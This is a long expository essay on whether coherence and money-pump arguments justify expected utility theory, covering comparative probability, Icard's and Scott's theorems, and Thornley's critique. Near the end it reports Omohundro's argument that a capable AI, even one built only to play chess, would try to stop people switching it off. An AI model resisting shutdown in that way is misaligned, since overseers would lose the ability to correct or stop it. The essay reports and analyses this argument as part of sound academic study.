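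So what is wrong with the five-state ranking, apart from the arithmetic? Snow offers an answer that doesn't involve bets. People who compare likelihoods trade advantages off against one another, so they must be able to compare the margin by which one event is more likely than another. If {a, c} is more likely than {d}, then a is more likely than the margin of d over c. The other judgments give similar comparisons:

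- The likelihood of a exceeds the margin of d over c.
- The margin of d over c exceeds the margin of b over a.
- The margin of b over a exceeds the margin of {c, d} over e.
- The margin of {c, d} over e exceeds the likelihood of a.

This is the explorer's cycle again, among differences in likelihood instead of events. The weights make all four quantities equal to 3, but the agent considers each greater than the next.

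Regoli reports another objection, which affects only rankings like the one on six states. Kaplan and Fine showed in 1977 that a ranking can be extended to any number of independent repetitions of the same experiment if and only if some probability at least almost fits the ranking.

### Scott's condition

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott stated the general condition that the example violates. Take two lists of events, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ, in which events may appear more than once. Suppose that every state belongs to as many events on the first list as on the second. Scott's condition is:

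if Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i, then Aᵢ ∼ Bᵢ for every i.

If a probability fits the ranking, Scott's condition must hold, because the probabilities on the two lists have the same sum. The converse is harder to prove. If a ranking on a finite set of states is complete, puts no event below the impossible one, puts the certain event above the impossible one, and satisfies Scott's condition, then some probability fits it. Snow points out that this already follows from the results of 1959, though Scott proved it differently.

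The familiar requirements are special cases. The explorer's lists are (first, second, third) and (second, third, first), each of which contains every island once. For the condition on disjoint events, let C overlap neither A nor B, and suppose that A ≽ B but B ∪ C ≻ A ∪ C. The lists (A, B ∪ C) and (B, A ∪ C) contain every state equally often, so the general condition rules this out too. Conder and Slinko note that, for rankings without ties, the general condition adds nothing new until one combines four comparisons, the number needed for the five-state example.

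With more states, finding a conflict can require combining more comparisons. If there are no ties, checking combinations of up to four different comparisons is enough for five states, and up to five is enough for six. Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 would always be enough for n states. Conder and Slinko refuted this with seven states whose weights are 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11. By breaking ties as before, they obtained a ranking that passes every test with six or fewer comparisons and fails one with seven. No more than n + 1 different comparisons are ever needed, but a single comparison may have to appear several times. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, interprets the number needed as a measure of how rational an agent must be to evaluate any portfolio of bets on n states correctly, which implies that even a quite careful agent could miss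 a conflict.

### Icard's theorem

Scott gave no reason to care how often each state appears on two lists, but the philosopher Thomas Icard gave a practical one in 2016. He proved that an agent is systematically exposed to dominated choices if and only if no probability, and no set of probabilities, fits its judgments of likelihood.

Tickets are again a convenient way to see how this works. An agent that judges A at least as likely as B is willing to give up a ticket on B for a ticket on A. If it judges A strictly more likely, it considers the swap an improvement and will pay some small fee for it. A trader can offer any finite package of such swaps, and can repeat a swap as often as they like. In the five-state example, the four judgments lead to these changes in the agent's payoff:

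| Gives up a ticket on | Gets a ticket on | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {d} | {a, c} | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| {b, c} | {a, d} | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| {a, e} | {c, d} | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| {a, c, d} | {b, e} | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| All four | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent considers every swap an improvement, yet together they change nothing. If it has paid anything for them, it is worse off in every state.

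One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If a probability P fits the ranking, swapping B for A changes the expected payoff by P(A) − P(B), which is positive for a strict judgment and never negative. A package with at least one strict swap therefore has a positive expected gain, so it must bring a gain in some state. This remains true if the swaps carry small enough fees.

The proof of the other direction, that an agent nobody can exploit has a probability, uses geometry. Suppose for simplicity that all the judgments are strict. Each swap is a point with one coordinate for each state, such as (1, 0, 1, −1, 0) for the first row of the table. Let K be the set of all weighted averages of these points, and let N be the set of points with no positive coordinate.

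1. If K and N had a point in common, some mixture of swaps would bring no gain in any state. The proportions in the mixture could be fractions, and multiplying by a common denominator would turn it into a package of whole swaps that exploits the agent. So K and N do not meet.
2. Both sets are convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and K is also closed and bounded. A hyperplane, which is the counterpart of a flat plane in more dimensions, therefore separates them. In other words, there are numbers p₁, …, pₙ such that p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ is positive at every point of K and at most zero at every point of N.
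3. None of these numbers is negative. If p₁ were, the sum would be positive at (−1, 0, …, 0), which belongs to N.
4. Dividing the numbers by their total gives a probability P. At the point for a swap of B for A, the sum is P(A) − P(B). It is positive, so P fits the judgment.

The same argument needs more care when someone judges two events equally likely. Regoli reviews several such results, which go back to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg.

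The proof doesn't require the agent to compare every pair of events. An agent with gaps in its ranking may have many probabilities that fit the judgments it does make. We can describe it by a set of these, with A ranked as more likely than B when every probability in the set gives A the higher value. So gaps alone don't expose an agent to exploitation, as was also true for preferences. *Comparative Expectations* goes further, with a coherence criterion that applies to any collection of gambles and requires neither completeness nor transitivity. The criterion still rules out accepting a gamble that might be worse than an available alternative and can't be better.

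In the five-state example, a trader who charges no fee can't make the agent lose. Under the probability that almost fits, every state has positive probability and no acceptable swap has a negative expected payoff, so any package of free swaps that loses money in one state gains money in another. Slinko notes more generally that the absence of arbitrage, a sure profit for the trader, does not guarantee a fitting probability. Snow concedes that judging one portfolio better than another with identical payoffs is less dramatic than a sure loss. The trader needs no fee against the six-state ranking, because no probability even almost fits it. By a theorem in Regoli's survey, some package of acceptable swaps then loses money in every state.

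### When bets add up

The argument also assumes that the agent judges each swap as if it were the only one. Slinko's treatment of comparative probability shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. He represents the judgment that A is more likely than B as a gamble that pays 1 if only A occurs and −1 if only B occurs. The condition on disjoint events and transitivity then amount to a limited rule of addition, under which the sum of two desirable gambles is also desirable, provided that its payoff stays between −1 and 1 in every state.

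No two rows in the table above satisfy that proviso. The first two add up to 2 in state a, the first and third add up to 2 in state c, and each of the other pairs reaches 2 or −2 in some state. The conditions for comparative probability therefore fail to detect the conflict. Detecting it requires combining gambles without the limit, and an agent might object to that. An agent that has already taken a gamble that pays if c is true may not want to double its stake on c, even if it would have accepted the second gamble on its own. For example, a second dollar may be worth less to it than the first.

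De Finetti's better-known argument for probability makes a stronger assumption of the same kind. The agent names a price q(A) for each event A and will buy or sell any number of tickets on A at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that loses the agent money whatever happens. De Finetti's theorem is that an agent's prices are safe from Dutch books if and only if they form a probability. The crucial axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states it, is that when A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* (2004) gives one Dutch book argument for this axiom and another for its extension to infinitely many events.

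Suppose A and B cannot both occur, and the agent will buy or sell tickets on A for 30 cents, on B for 30 cents and on A ∪ B for 50 cents. A trader sells it the first two tickets and buys the third from it. The payoffs cancel in every state, so the agent loses 10 cents. If its price for A ∪ B were above 60 cents, the trader would profit by reversing the trades.

But suppose the agent would pay 30 cents for either ticket alone and only 50 for both. After buying the first ticket for 30 cents, it would refuse the second at that price, so the trader could not sell it both. The theorem rules this out by requiring the agent to accept together any bets it would accept singly, at any stakes. This is a reasonable approximation for small sums, since an extra dollar means about as much to most people whether or not they have just won another. The requirement is, however, an assumption about how the agent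 values money, and it goes beyond dominance.

Icard's argument requires less than de Finetti's, because to make a swap the agent only has to judge which of two events is more likely, not name a price or say how many tickets on A are worth one ticket on B. The argument still depends on how the swaps combine.

### Tickets and likely dominance

An agent that follows likely dominance satisfies the assumption about separate swaps. As in Dougherty's money pump, the money it could win elsewhere doesn't affect its choices, so it prefers to trade a ticket on B for one on A whenever A is more likely, and it has no reason to stop doubling its stakes.

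An agent with the five-state ranking accepts all four swaps. It would refuse to pay a fee for any of the first three because they have tied states, but the fourth has none. With a 50-cent fee, the fourth swap leaves the agent 50 cents better off in b and e and $1.50 worse off in a, c and d. The agent pays because it ranks {b, e} as more likely than {a, c, d}. After all four swaps, it has the same ticket payoffs as at the start, minus 50 cents. Any fee below a dollar would work, so the agent can lose a substantial amount even though its ranking almost fits a probability.

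The theorem does not let us infer from such an agent's losses that its beliefs are defective. In the earlier example of three equally likely states, a probability fits perfectly. A trader offers to swap a ticket on each single state for a ticket on the other two, at 50 cents a swap. Each swap leaves the agent better off with probability 2/3, so it makes all three. The tickets it receives pay $2 in total and those it gave up would have paid $1, but it spent $1.50 on the swaps, so it loses 50 cents for certain. An agent that valued the tickets by their expected payoffs would have paid at most a third of a dollar for each swap and could not have lost. The fee in Icard's argument can be as small as one likes. Here a small fee causes no sure loss, and the agent loses because likely dominance accepts a large fee as readily as a small one.

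This agent considers the three states equally likely, as anyone would with a fair three-sided die, but it ignores the size of gains and losses. It will buy a ticket at any price below a dollar if the event is more likely than not, and sell one at any price above zero if the event is less likely than not. It therefore pays 90 cents each for tickets on the three pairs of states, $2.70 in all, and collects exactly $2. De Finetti's method, which treats prices as degrees of belief, would wrongly imply that the agent is nearly certain of each pair and has incoherent beliefs.

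An agent's ranking may be a possibility ordering. If state 1 is more plausible than state 2, such an ordering ranks {1, 2} level with {1}. A probability could match this only by giving state 2 zero weight, so in general no probability fits. But likely dominance ignores the states that two events share. If the agent is offered a free swap of a ticket on {1} for one on {1, 2}, it accepts, because the new ticket is better in state 2 and worse nowhere. When no two states are equally plausible, all its swaps follow a probability whose weights double from each state to the next more plausible one, and no trader can exploit them for a small enough fee. Snow shows that one can translate the ordering and the probability into each other without loss, and he concludes that no condition on rankings alone can be both necessary for rational belief and sufficient for probability. Icard's theorem therefore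 has to concern the ranking an agent acts on when it swaps tickets, which may differ from the one it would give if asked which event is more plausible.

Equally plausible states are more of a problem. Suppose there are three, and the agent holds tickets on {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which together pay $2 in every state. It doesn't mind swapping each ticket for one on the remaining state, but after all three swaps it gets only $1 in every state. As in the drift from f to h, its preferences permit this without requiring it. Treating the ties as gaps removes the conflict, because a set of probabilities then fits the remaining strict judgments.

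### How much dominance leaves open

If an agent accepts that bets add up and avoids every dominated package, then on a finite set of states at least one probability fits its ranking of events, and usually many do. Regoli quotes Fishburn's exact condition for uniqueness. When every state has positive probability, the probability on n states is unique if and only if the ranking's ties between disjoint events give n − 1 independent equations. For example, if the first of three states ties with the second and the second ties with the third, each must have probability 1/3.

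If a ranking without ties fits one probability, it always fits others too, and these can differ considerably. The probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 rank the eight events in the same order as 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03. Yet to someone who goes by expected payoff, a $1 ticket on the last state is worth 25 cents under the first set and 3 cents under the second. No argument from swaps of equal tickets can decide between them, since the agent would make the same swaps in either case. Narrowing the range would require further comparisons, for instance with coin tosses or several tickets at once, which the agent may not have made.

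Dominance over tickets also does not constrain how much better one outcome is than another. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* derives a utility function and a unique probability, but it assumes conditions on preference as well as confidence. Choices among tickets alone do not show whether an agent maximizes expected utility or follows likely dominance, although the two kinds of agent choose differently between f and h when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25.

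## Do coherence arguments need a representation theorem?

None of the money pumps against cyclic preferences used a utility function, and Icard's theorem about tickets yields probabilities but no utilities. Many writers still treat such results as reasons to maximize expected utility. They call them coherence arguments, meaning arguments that an agent violating some axiom of preference can end up with a dominated result. Three claims often run together under this name:

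- Some series of offers leads an agent with cyclic preferences to a dominated result.
- An agent that no series of offers can lead to a dominated result satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory.
- An agent that satisfies all those axioms maximizes expected utility.

A trader only has to know an agent's cyclic preferences to exploit the agent, whether or not a formula represents those preferences. The skew-symmetric formula represents likely dominance, but a trader can still collect fees from an agent whose preferences follow likely dominance and form a cycle.

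It is much harder to show that avoiding dominated results requires all the axioms. This takes a sound money pump for each axiom, because an agent can violate an axiom that has no pump without ever losing anything. Only the last step, from the axioms to expected utility, requires a representation theorem. That theorem may also need structural axioms, and no trader can exploit an agent for violating those.

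### Which axioms have a pump

The table covers von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for lotteries with known probabilities, followed by Savage's six postulates.

| Axiom | Is there a pump? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | yes | the agent may not break ties by what it has turned down |
| Transitivity | yes | against cycles, only reachable options count; against other violations, completeness and a further premise about fees or dominance |
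| Independence | yes | against reversed preferences, only reachable options count; for the full axiom, also completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | almost | the trader has to give up something, though very little |
| P1, ordering | yes | as for completeness and transitivity |
| P2, sure-thing principle | yes, against reversed preferences | as for independence |
| P3, monotonicity | sometimes | the agent's tastes must not depend on the state |
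| P4, independence of beliefs from tastes | no | the value of a prize may depend on the state |
| P5, nontriviality | no | an agent that is indifferent to everything has nothing to lose |
| P6, event continuity | no | expected utility maximizers with finitely many states violate it and are still safe |

The earlier money pumps exploit violations of completeness and transitivity. People who make Allais's choices violate independence, because mixing the same third lottery into two options reverses their preference between them. Gustafsson gives a money pump that works against these people.

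Suppose someone prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400, but prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. He holds a 100-ticket lottery that pays $2,500 if the winning ticket is numbered 2 to 34 and nothing otherwise. A trader offers to leave him alone for a dollar. If he refuses, the trader will wait until they both learn whether the winning ticket is among the first 34. If it is, the trader will offer him $2,400 in exchange for his lottery.

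He knows he would accept. Refusing to pay the dollar would therefore give him a 34 percent chance of $2,400, which he likes less than his original lottery minus a dollar. So he pays, although he could have kept the lottery for free by refusing both offers.

If he instead prefers the 33/34 chance of $2,500 to a certain $2,400, the trader can use Allais's other choice, in which he takes $2,400 whatever the ticket. He will pay a dollar to prevent a swap that he would later make. Another of Gustafsson's pumps works whether he prefers that gamble or the certain $2,400. A coin toss gives him the option he likes less from one of Allais's two choices, and he can then pay $2 to swap it for the one he prefers. Overall, swapping leaves him with the same chances of the same prizes as not swapping, but costs $2. So he would rather pay $1 before the toss to rule out the swap, even though he could have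 kept the original gamble for nothing.

A similar pump works against an agent that violates Savage's sure-thing principle, and it doesn't require numerical probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers fAh to gAh but prefers gAk to fAk. After learning that A has occurred, it will presumably prefer either f or g. If it would prefer f, the trader starts it with gAk and plans to offer f for g if A occurs. If it would prefer g, the trader starts it with fAh and plans to offer g for f. In both cases, the agent pays in advance to avoid a swap that it knows it would make.

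The pump argument assumes that the agent's choice between f and g after A doesn't depend on what it would have received if A had not occurred. Some people defend Allais's choices by denying this. They say winning nothing feels worse to someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. The pump shows what their view commits them to, but it is unlikely to change their minds.

The pumps also do not establish the full independence axiom. They rule out a preference that reverses when both options are mixed with the same third lottery, but not one that becomes indifference. Gustafsson extends the argument to cover indifference. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between their mixtures with C. Gustafsson introduces A⁻, a slightly worse version of A that is still better than B. The mixture of A⁻ with C must then be worse than the mixture of B with C, which is another reversal. This step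 relies on transitivity and a dominance principle, and his argument for transitivity relies on completeness.

Rejecting his argument for completeness therefore weakens much of the rest of his case. But his arguments against cycles and reversed preferences don't use completeness, and neither does his argument for Strong Acyclicity, which Bradley calls Suzumura consistency. So an agent with gaps in its preferences may still face money pumps if it violates these weaker conditions.

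### Tastes that depend on the state

An agent can violate P3 and P4 without any risk of exploitation. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and an agent values an umbrella and an ice cream as follows, with nothing worth 0:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 4 | 1 |
| Ice cream | 1 | 3 |

On average, the umbrella is worth 2.5 and the ice cream 2, so the agent would rather have the umbrella if it doesn't know the weather. But if it is sunny, the agent would rather have the ice cream, which violates P3. The agent also violates P4, because it would rather bet on rain if the prize is an umbrella and on sun if the prize is an ice cream.

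The agent gives every plan a single average value and uses the same figures after learning the weather. The plan that looks best at the start therefore still looks best later, so the agent never has to pay for something it could have kept. Even an agent that ranks all prizes in the same order in every state can violate P4 without such a loss, because the differences between prizes may matter more in some states than in others.

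One can make this agent an ordinary expected utility maximizer by distinguishing "an umbrella in the rain" from "an umbrella in the sun". But then Savage's constant acts include one that yields an umbrella in the rain even when it is sunny.

Statewise dominance assumes P3. By its definition, the plan "umbrella whatever the weather" dominates "umbrella if it rains, ice cream if it is sunny", because the agent ranks the umbrella above the ice cream overall. Yet the second plan is better for this agent, who prefers ice cream when it is sunny. So an argument that agents must avoid dominated acts cannot show that their tastes must be the same in every state.

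### Continuity and an agent without a score

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death to get the second bar.

Suppose this person holds a lottery that will almost certainly yield two candy bars but might kill him. He would pay a fixed fee to remove even the smallest risk of death, so a trader can collect the fee in return for almost nothing. Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument and adds a separate principle that condemns such payments. He also argues that anyone who prefers one outcome to another by an infinite amount should pay any finite sum for the slightest increase in the chance of the better one, which seems fanatical. That may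 be a good reason to reject the preferences, but the person who pays does get something he wants.

With a finite set of states, an agent can violate continuity without even this drawback. The lexicographic agent, which compares acts state by state in order of plausibility, does so when its payoffs form a continuum. In that case, no numerical score can represent its preferences, so it cannot be maximizing expected utility in the usual sense.

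No trader can exploit this agent, even though no expected-utility formula fits its preferences. It ranks all its plans from best to worst, with every dominated plan below the plans that dominate it. When it rules out some states, it compares the remaining plans in the same way as before, so any change of plan that then looked like an improvement would already have looked better at the start. The agent therefore keeps to its best plan and never ends up with a dominated one.

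### Thornley's thesis

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists.

Thornley went through the results that people cite. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey link axioms to an expected-utility formula, but they don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems involve sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Thornley traced the claim to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity and mistook a ban on cycles for transitivity.

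Thornley doesn't count money-pump arguments as theorems, because they rest on assumptions that may be false, such as the assumption that only reachable options matter. This is partly a question of what to call a theorem, since any valid argument becomes one if its assumptions are included in the statement. Icard's result is a coherence theorem for beliefs in this sense.

His thesis is still right about the general claim, which is false, not merely unproven. Petersen's agents have incomplete preferences and never end up with a result they find worse than one they could have planned for. The agent that compares acts state by state, in order of plausibility, has complete preferences and also avoids dominated results.

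One critic replied that a rock also has no utility function and can't be exploited. He asked for a capable agent that no one could view as maximizing expected utility and that still avoids dominated strategies. Thornley answered that a rock does fit a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. His own example was an arbitrarily capable agent that prefers A to A⁻ and has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

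Another critic objected that an agent with one such gap is almost the same as an expected utility maximizer. Thornley accepted this for a single gap, but an agent can have any number of gaps, and may then behave quite differently. The disagreement is now about which agents are likely or worth studying, a question that a theorem about all agents was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The complete class theorem

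The critic who mentioned the rock also appealed to the complete class theorem, which connects dominated strategies with expected utility. The statistician Abraham Wald proved it in the 1940s. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation. In the simplest case, there are finitely many states, actions and observations, and the agent may choose at random. A policy is then undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

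Savage's omelet illustrates this. The first three rows below use the losses from the earlier example. In the last row, a neighbour offers to deal with the egg.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 0 | −50 |
| Break it into a saucer | −1 | −1 |
| Throw it away | −5 | 0 |
| Give it to the neighbour | −3 | −0.8 |

None of the first three acts dominates giving the egg to the neighbour. But if the cook tosses a coin between using the saucer and throwing the egg away, her expected utility is −3 if the egg is good and −0.5 if it is rotten. So the coin toss dominates giving the egg to the neighbour.

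The theorem implies that no probability can make the neighbour the best choice. The neighbour is better than the saucer only if the probability of a good egg is below about 0.09, and better than throwing the egg away only if that probability is above about 0.29. The general proof treats each policy as a point with one coordinate per state and uses a hyperplane to separate the available points from those that would dominate the chosen policy. The hyperplane's coefficients give the probabilities, much as in the proof of Icard's theorem.

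Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Without such preferences, policies have no utilities, so there are no points to separate. The critic proposed using money pumps to justify these axioms, swapping incomparable options in whatever direction was needed. An agent can block those swaps by refusing anything worse than what it has already turned down.

The theorem also makes a substantial assumption about risk. The figure of −0.5 is the average of −1 and 0, so the cook must already value a coin toss by its expected utility. The theorem then extends expected utility from known chances to states with unknown probabilities.

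A cook who follows likely dominance doesn't meet this condition. If the egg is good, the coin toss gives −1 or −5 instead of the neighbour's −3. If it is rotten, the toss gives −1 or 0 instead of −0.8. Either way, the toss is equally likely to turn out better or worse than the neighbour's offer, so she is indifferent between the two acts. By her standards the offer isn't dominated, and the theorem gives her no reason to think otherwise.

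### Deriving probabilities and utilities from bets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, while de Finetti assumes in his Dutch book arguments that an agent values bets in proportion to their stakes. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Abram Demski tried to avoid both assumptions by deriving probabilities and utilities together.

His agent chooses which of several propositions it would rather have true. He adds imaginary sums of money and contracts that pay if a given proposition is true. A bookie offers the agent a series of choices, then checks whether some of the propositions are true and pays out the contracts. A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that never leaves the agent better off than if it had kept its starting position, and leaves it worse off in at least one case.

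Demski proves that an agent can be immune to these strategies if and only if a probability and a utility function fit its choices. For example, if A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" must be the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike Savage, he doesn't need to assume that the agent already has beliefs about endless coin tosses.

The probabilities and utilities may be nonstandard, however. They can include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Numbers of this kind can describe the agent that compares acts in order of plausibility. Take three states and an infinitesimal ε, and give an act that pays r₁, r₂ and r₃ the score

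r₁ + εr₂ + ε²r₃.

Any ordinary advantage in the first state outweighs everything in the other two, and any advantage in the second outweighs everything in the third. Dividing by 1 + ε + ε² turns the weights into probabilities. So this agent maximizes expected utility if probabilities can be infinitesimal. In general, though, the utilities are far from unique, because they depend on arbitrary choices in Demski's construction.

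He builds in completeness by requiring the agent to pick at least one option from every menu, since "the agent has to make a choice". But choosing f over g doesn't show that the agent finds f at least as good as g. A different assumption does more to exclude gaps. If several options tie, taking any amount of money away from one must remove it from the acceptable choices. Agents with gaps violate this assumption, as do agents with a possibility ordering, because small fees don't break their ties.

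Demski himself disliked the set-up's long list of assumptions about money and its need for an agent that in effect forgets its earlier choices. He also wondered whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory. He suggested that money can make consistency "contagious". If an agent cares about one thing almost independently of everything else, trades in that thing can put pressure on the rest of its preferences to be consistent, but this doesn't apply to an agent that cares about nothing in this way.

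### Starting from dominance

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, works in the opposite direction, taking an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and asking what the agent ought to prefer. To justify starting with probabilities, he can rely on James Joyce's argument that if someone's degrees of belief are not probabilities, some alternative degrees of belief that are probabilities will be closer to the truth in every state.

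The first requirement is that the agent prefer an act that is better in every state. Easwaran then adds two requirements of indifference:

- Moving outcomes between equally probable states makes no difference.
- A loss in some states exactly cancels an equal gain in other states with the same total probability.

Suppose a bet pays 3 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Compared with a certain 1.5, the bet gains 1.5 on heads and loses 1.5 on tails, so the agent should be indifferent between them. A certain 1.5 is better than a certain 1 in both states. The agent should therefore prefer the bet to a certain 1, as expected utility implies.

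Easwaran proves that this method yields all the preferences of expected utility theory between acts with finite expected utility, and that they never conflict. It can also compare some acts with infinite expected utility. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ if this takes n tosses. A version that always pays one unit more is better in every state, so the method ranks it higher, although both games have infinite expected utility.

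He needs no representation theorem, but he must assume that indifference is transitive. The original three equally likely states show how much his argument depends on this assumption. Let c pay 2 in every state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| g | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Compared with c, f gains 1 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 3, while g gains 1 in state 3 and loses 1 in state 2. By Easwaran's second rule, f and c are equally good, and so are g and c. Likely dominance also ranks each act equal to c, because each does better than c in one state and worse in another. But it ranks f above g, because f does better in two of the three states. The agent therefore accepts every step of the argument for expected utility here except the use of transitivity to conclude that f and g are equally good.

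A money pump can support that transitivity. With small fees, the agent prefers f − 0.2 to g, g to c − 0.1, and c − 0.1 to f − 0.2. These preferences form an ordinary cycle, so the pump with the fee at the start applies.

Easwaran also considers a popular argument for expected utility that uses neither axioms nor money pumps. Over many independent choices, the acts with higher expected utility will very probably add up to a better total. But any actual series is finite, so the worse policy may still produce the better total. One then has to explain why a high probability of a better total is enough to justify a policy. The obvious explanation is a version of likely dominance, the principle that one should prefer whatever is likely enough to turn out better. As he points out, that principle contradicts expected utility when a small gain is very likely but there is also a slight chance of disaster.

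### A formula for every agent

If "representable" means that some formula of roughly the right shape fits an agent's preferences, then every agent is representable. *Great Expectations. Part I* (Chu and Halpern 2003) proves this for a generalized form of expected utility. One still multiplies the likelihood of each outcome by its utility and adds the results, but likelihoods and utilities need not be numbers, one may define multiplication and addition freely, and the relation "at least as great as" between the totals need not be transitive.

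The proof is short:

1. Let every event serve as its own likelihood and every outcome as its own utility.
2. To multiply an event by an outcome, pair each state in the event with that outcome.
3. To add two results, combine their pairs into one set.
4. The expected utility of an act is then the set of all its pairs of states and outcomes. For f, this is {(state 1, 3), (state 2, 2), (state 3, 1)}, which is just the act f again.
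5. Define one expected utility to be at least as great as another when the agent weakly prefers the first act to the second.

The agent with the preferences f ≻ g ≻ h ≻ f therefore maximizes generalized expected utility. So does an agent that always prefers the act with the worst outcomes. The only restriction is that the agent must treat two acts alike if they have the same outcome in every state. For instance, if the only outcomes are "wet" and "dry", no formula of this form can represent a preference for a red umbrella over a blue one.

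Chu and Halpern wanted a common framework in which one can add restrictions one at a time, and they don't offer it as advice on how to choose. They show which restriction matches each of Savage's postulates. P1 holds exactly when the relation between the expected utilities of acts is complete and transitive. For a large class of these formulas, P2 holds exactly when replacing a part shared by two totals never changes how they compare. Some restrictions that look substantial exclude no preference relations. For example, every preference relation still has a representation if one requires that adding the same amount to both sides preserve their order.

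A representation is informative only to the extent that its form excludes some preferences. The skew-symmetric formula, for example, allows cyclic preferences, while ordinary expected utility excludes them. To infer that an agent maximizes expected utility because it cannot be exploited, one has to justify excluding all the preferences that expected utility excludes, and the existence of a formula that represents the agent's preferences does not justify any of those exclusions.

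### What a formula reveals about the agent

Even when ordinary expected utility fits an agent's preferences, the agent need not hold the probabilities in the formula as beliefs. The philosopher Lyle Zynda made this objection with an alternative scale of belief. If P is the probability in the usual formula, let b(A) = 9P(A) + 1, so that b runs from 1 to 10. This is not a probability, because for events that cannot both occur,

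b(A ∪ B) = b(A) + b(B) − 1.

We can also describe an agent that maximizes expected utility with probability function p as having degrees of belief b = 9p + 1 and weighting each utility by b − 1. The weighted sum is nine times the expected utility, so maximizing it leads to the same choices. The agent's preferences alone therefore don't show that its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

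Easwaran draws on a similar criticism by Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, who reject the assumption that the probabilities a theorem constructs are the agent's real degrees of belief. They call this assumption "Representation Accuracy". It becomes true by definition if belief and utility are defined as whatever the formula contains, but then expected utility gives the agent no guidance. If her preferences don't fit the formula, she doesn't have those beliefs and utilities, so she can't have made a mistake about what they support.

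When tastes depend on the state, an agent's preferences don't determine even its numerical probabilities. The agent choosing between an umbrella and an ice cream gave rain a probability of 1/2. The same preferences fit a probability of 0.8 if the umbrella is worth 2.5 in rain or sun, while the ice cream is worth 0.625 in rain and 7.5 in sun. The products of probability and value are unchanged, so choices between plans can't reveal which description is correct.

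This may not matter for predicting choices among familiar options, but it can matter a great deal when the options change. With three states and outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, an agent that compares acts state by state, starting with the most plausible, makes the same choices as one that maximizes 9r₁ + 3r₂ + r₃. Now add an outcome worth 10, and offer both agents a choice between an act that yields 1, 0, 0 and one that yields 0, 10, 0. The first agent takes the first act because it is better in the most plausible state. The second agent takes the other act because it scores 30 rather than 9. No trader can exploit either agent, so we could not have used a coherence argument to predict which act an agent with their shared record of choices would take.

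## Modelling artificial agents

AI systems that nobody has built yet have no record of choices, so some writers have tried to predict their behavior from coherence arguments. They expect that a highly capable system won't give up things it values for nothing, and conclude that we can model it as an expected utility maximizer.

### The argument from Omohundro and Yudkowsky

Omohundro (2009) gave an early version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*. He argued that competition in markets and in nature removes cyclic preferences, but only where a competitor is already exploiting them. An AI system that can rewrite itself could look for every weakness in its preferences and remove those worth fixing. In the limit, he thought, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory. Even a system whose only goal was to play chess would then try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't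 win games while it is off.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about exchange rates in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, a loss of three apples. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and her second only if it is worth at most two.

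Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he suggests that if a powerful machine can't avoid some mistake, we probably won't be able to spot it either, so the machine will look coherent to us. This may be true of subtle mistakes, but we could spot an agent that follows likely dominance, because anyone who can read a table of three acts and three states can work out the three swaps that leave the agent 1.5 worse off.

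### Whether the prediction has any content

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that we can infer nothing about what an AI system will do from coherence alone, because every possible behavior maximizes some utility function. For any behavior, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

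*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) considers a money pump in which an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may simply value having a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

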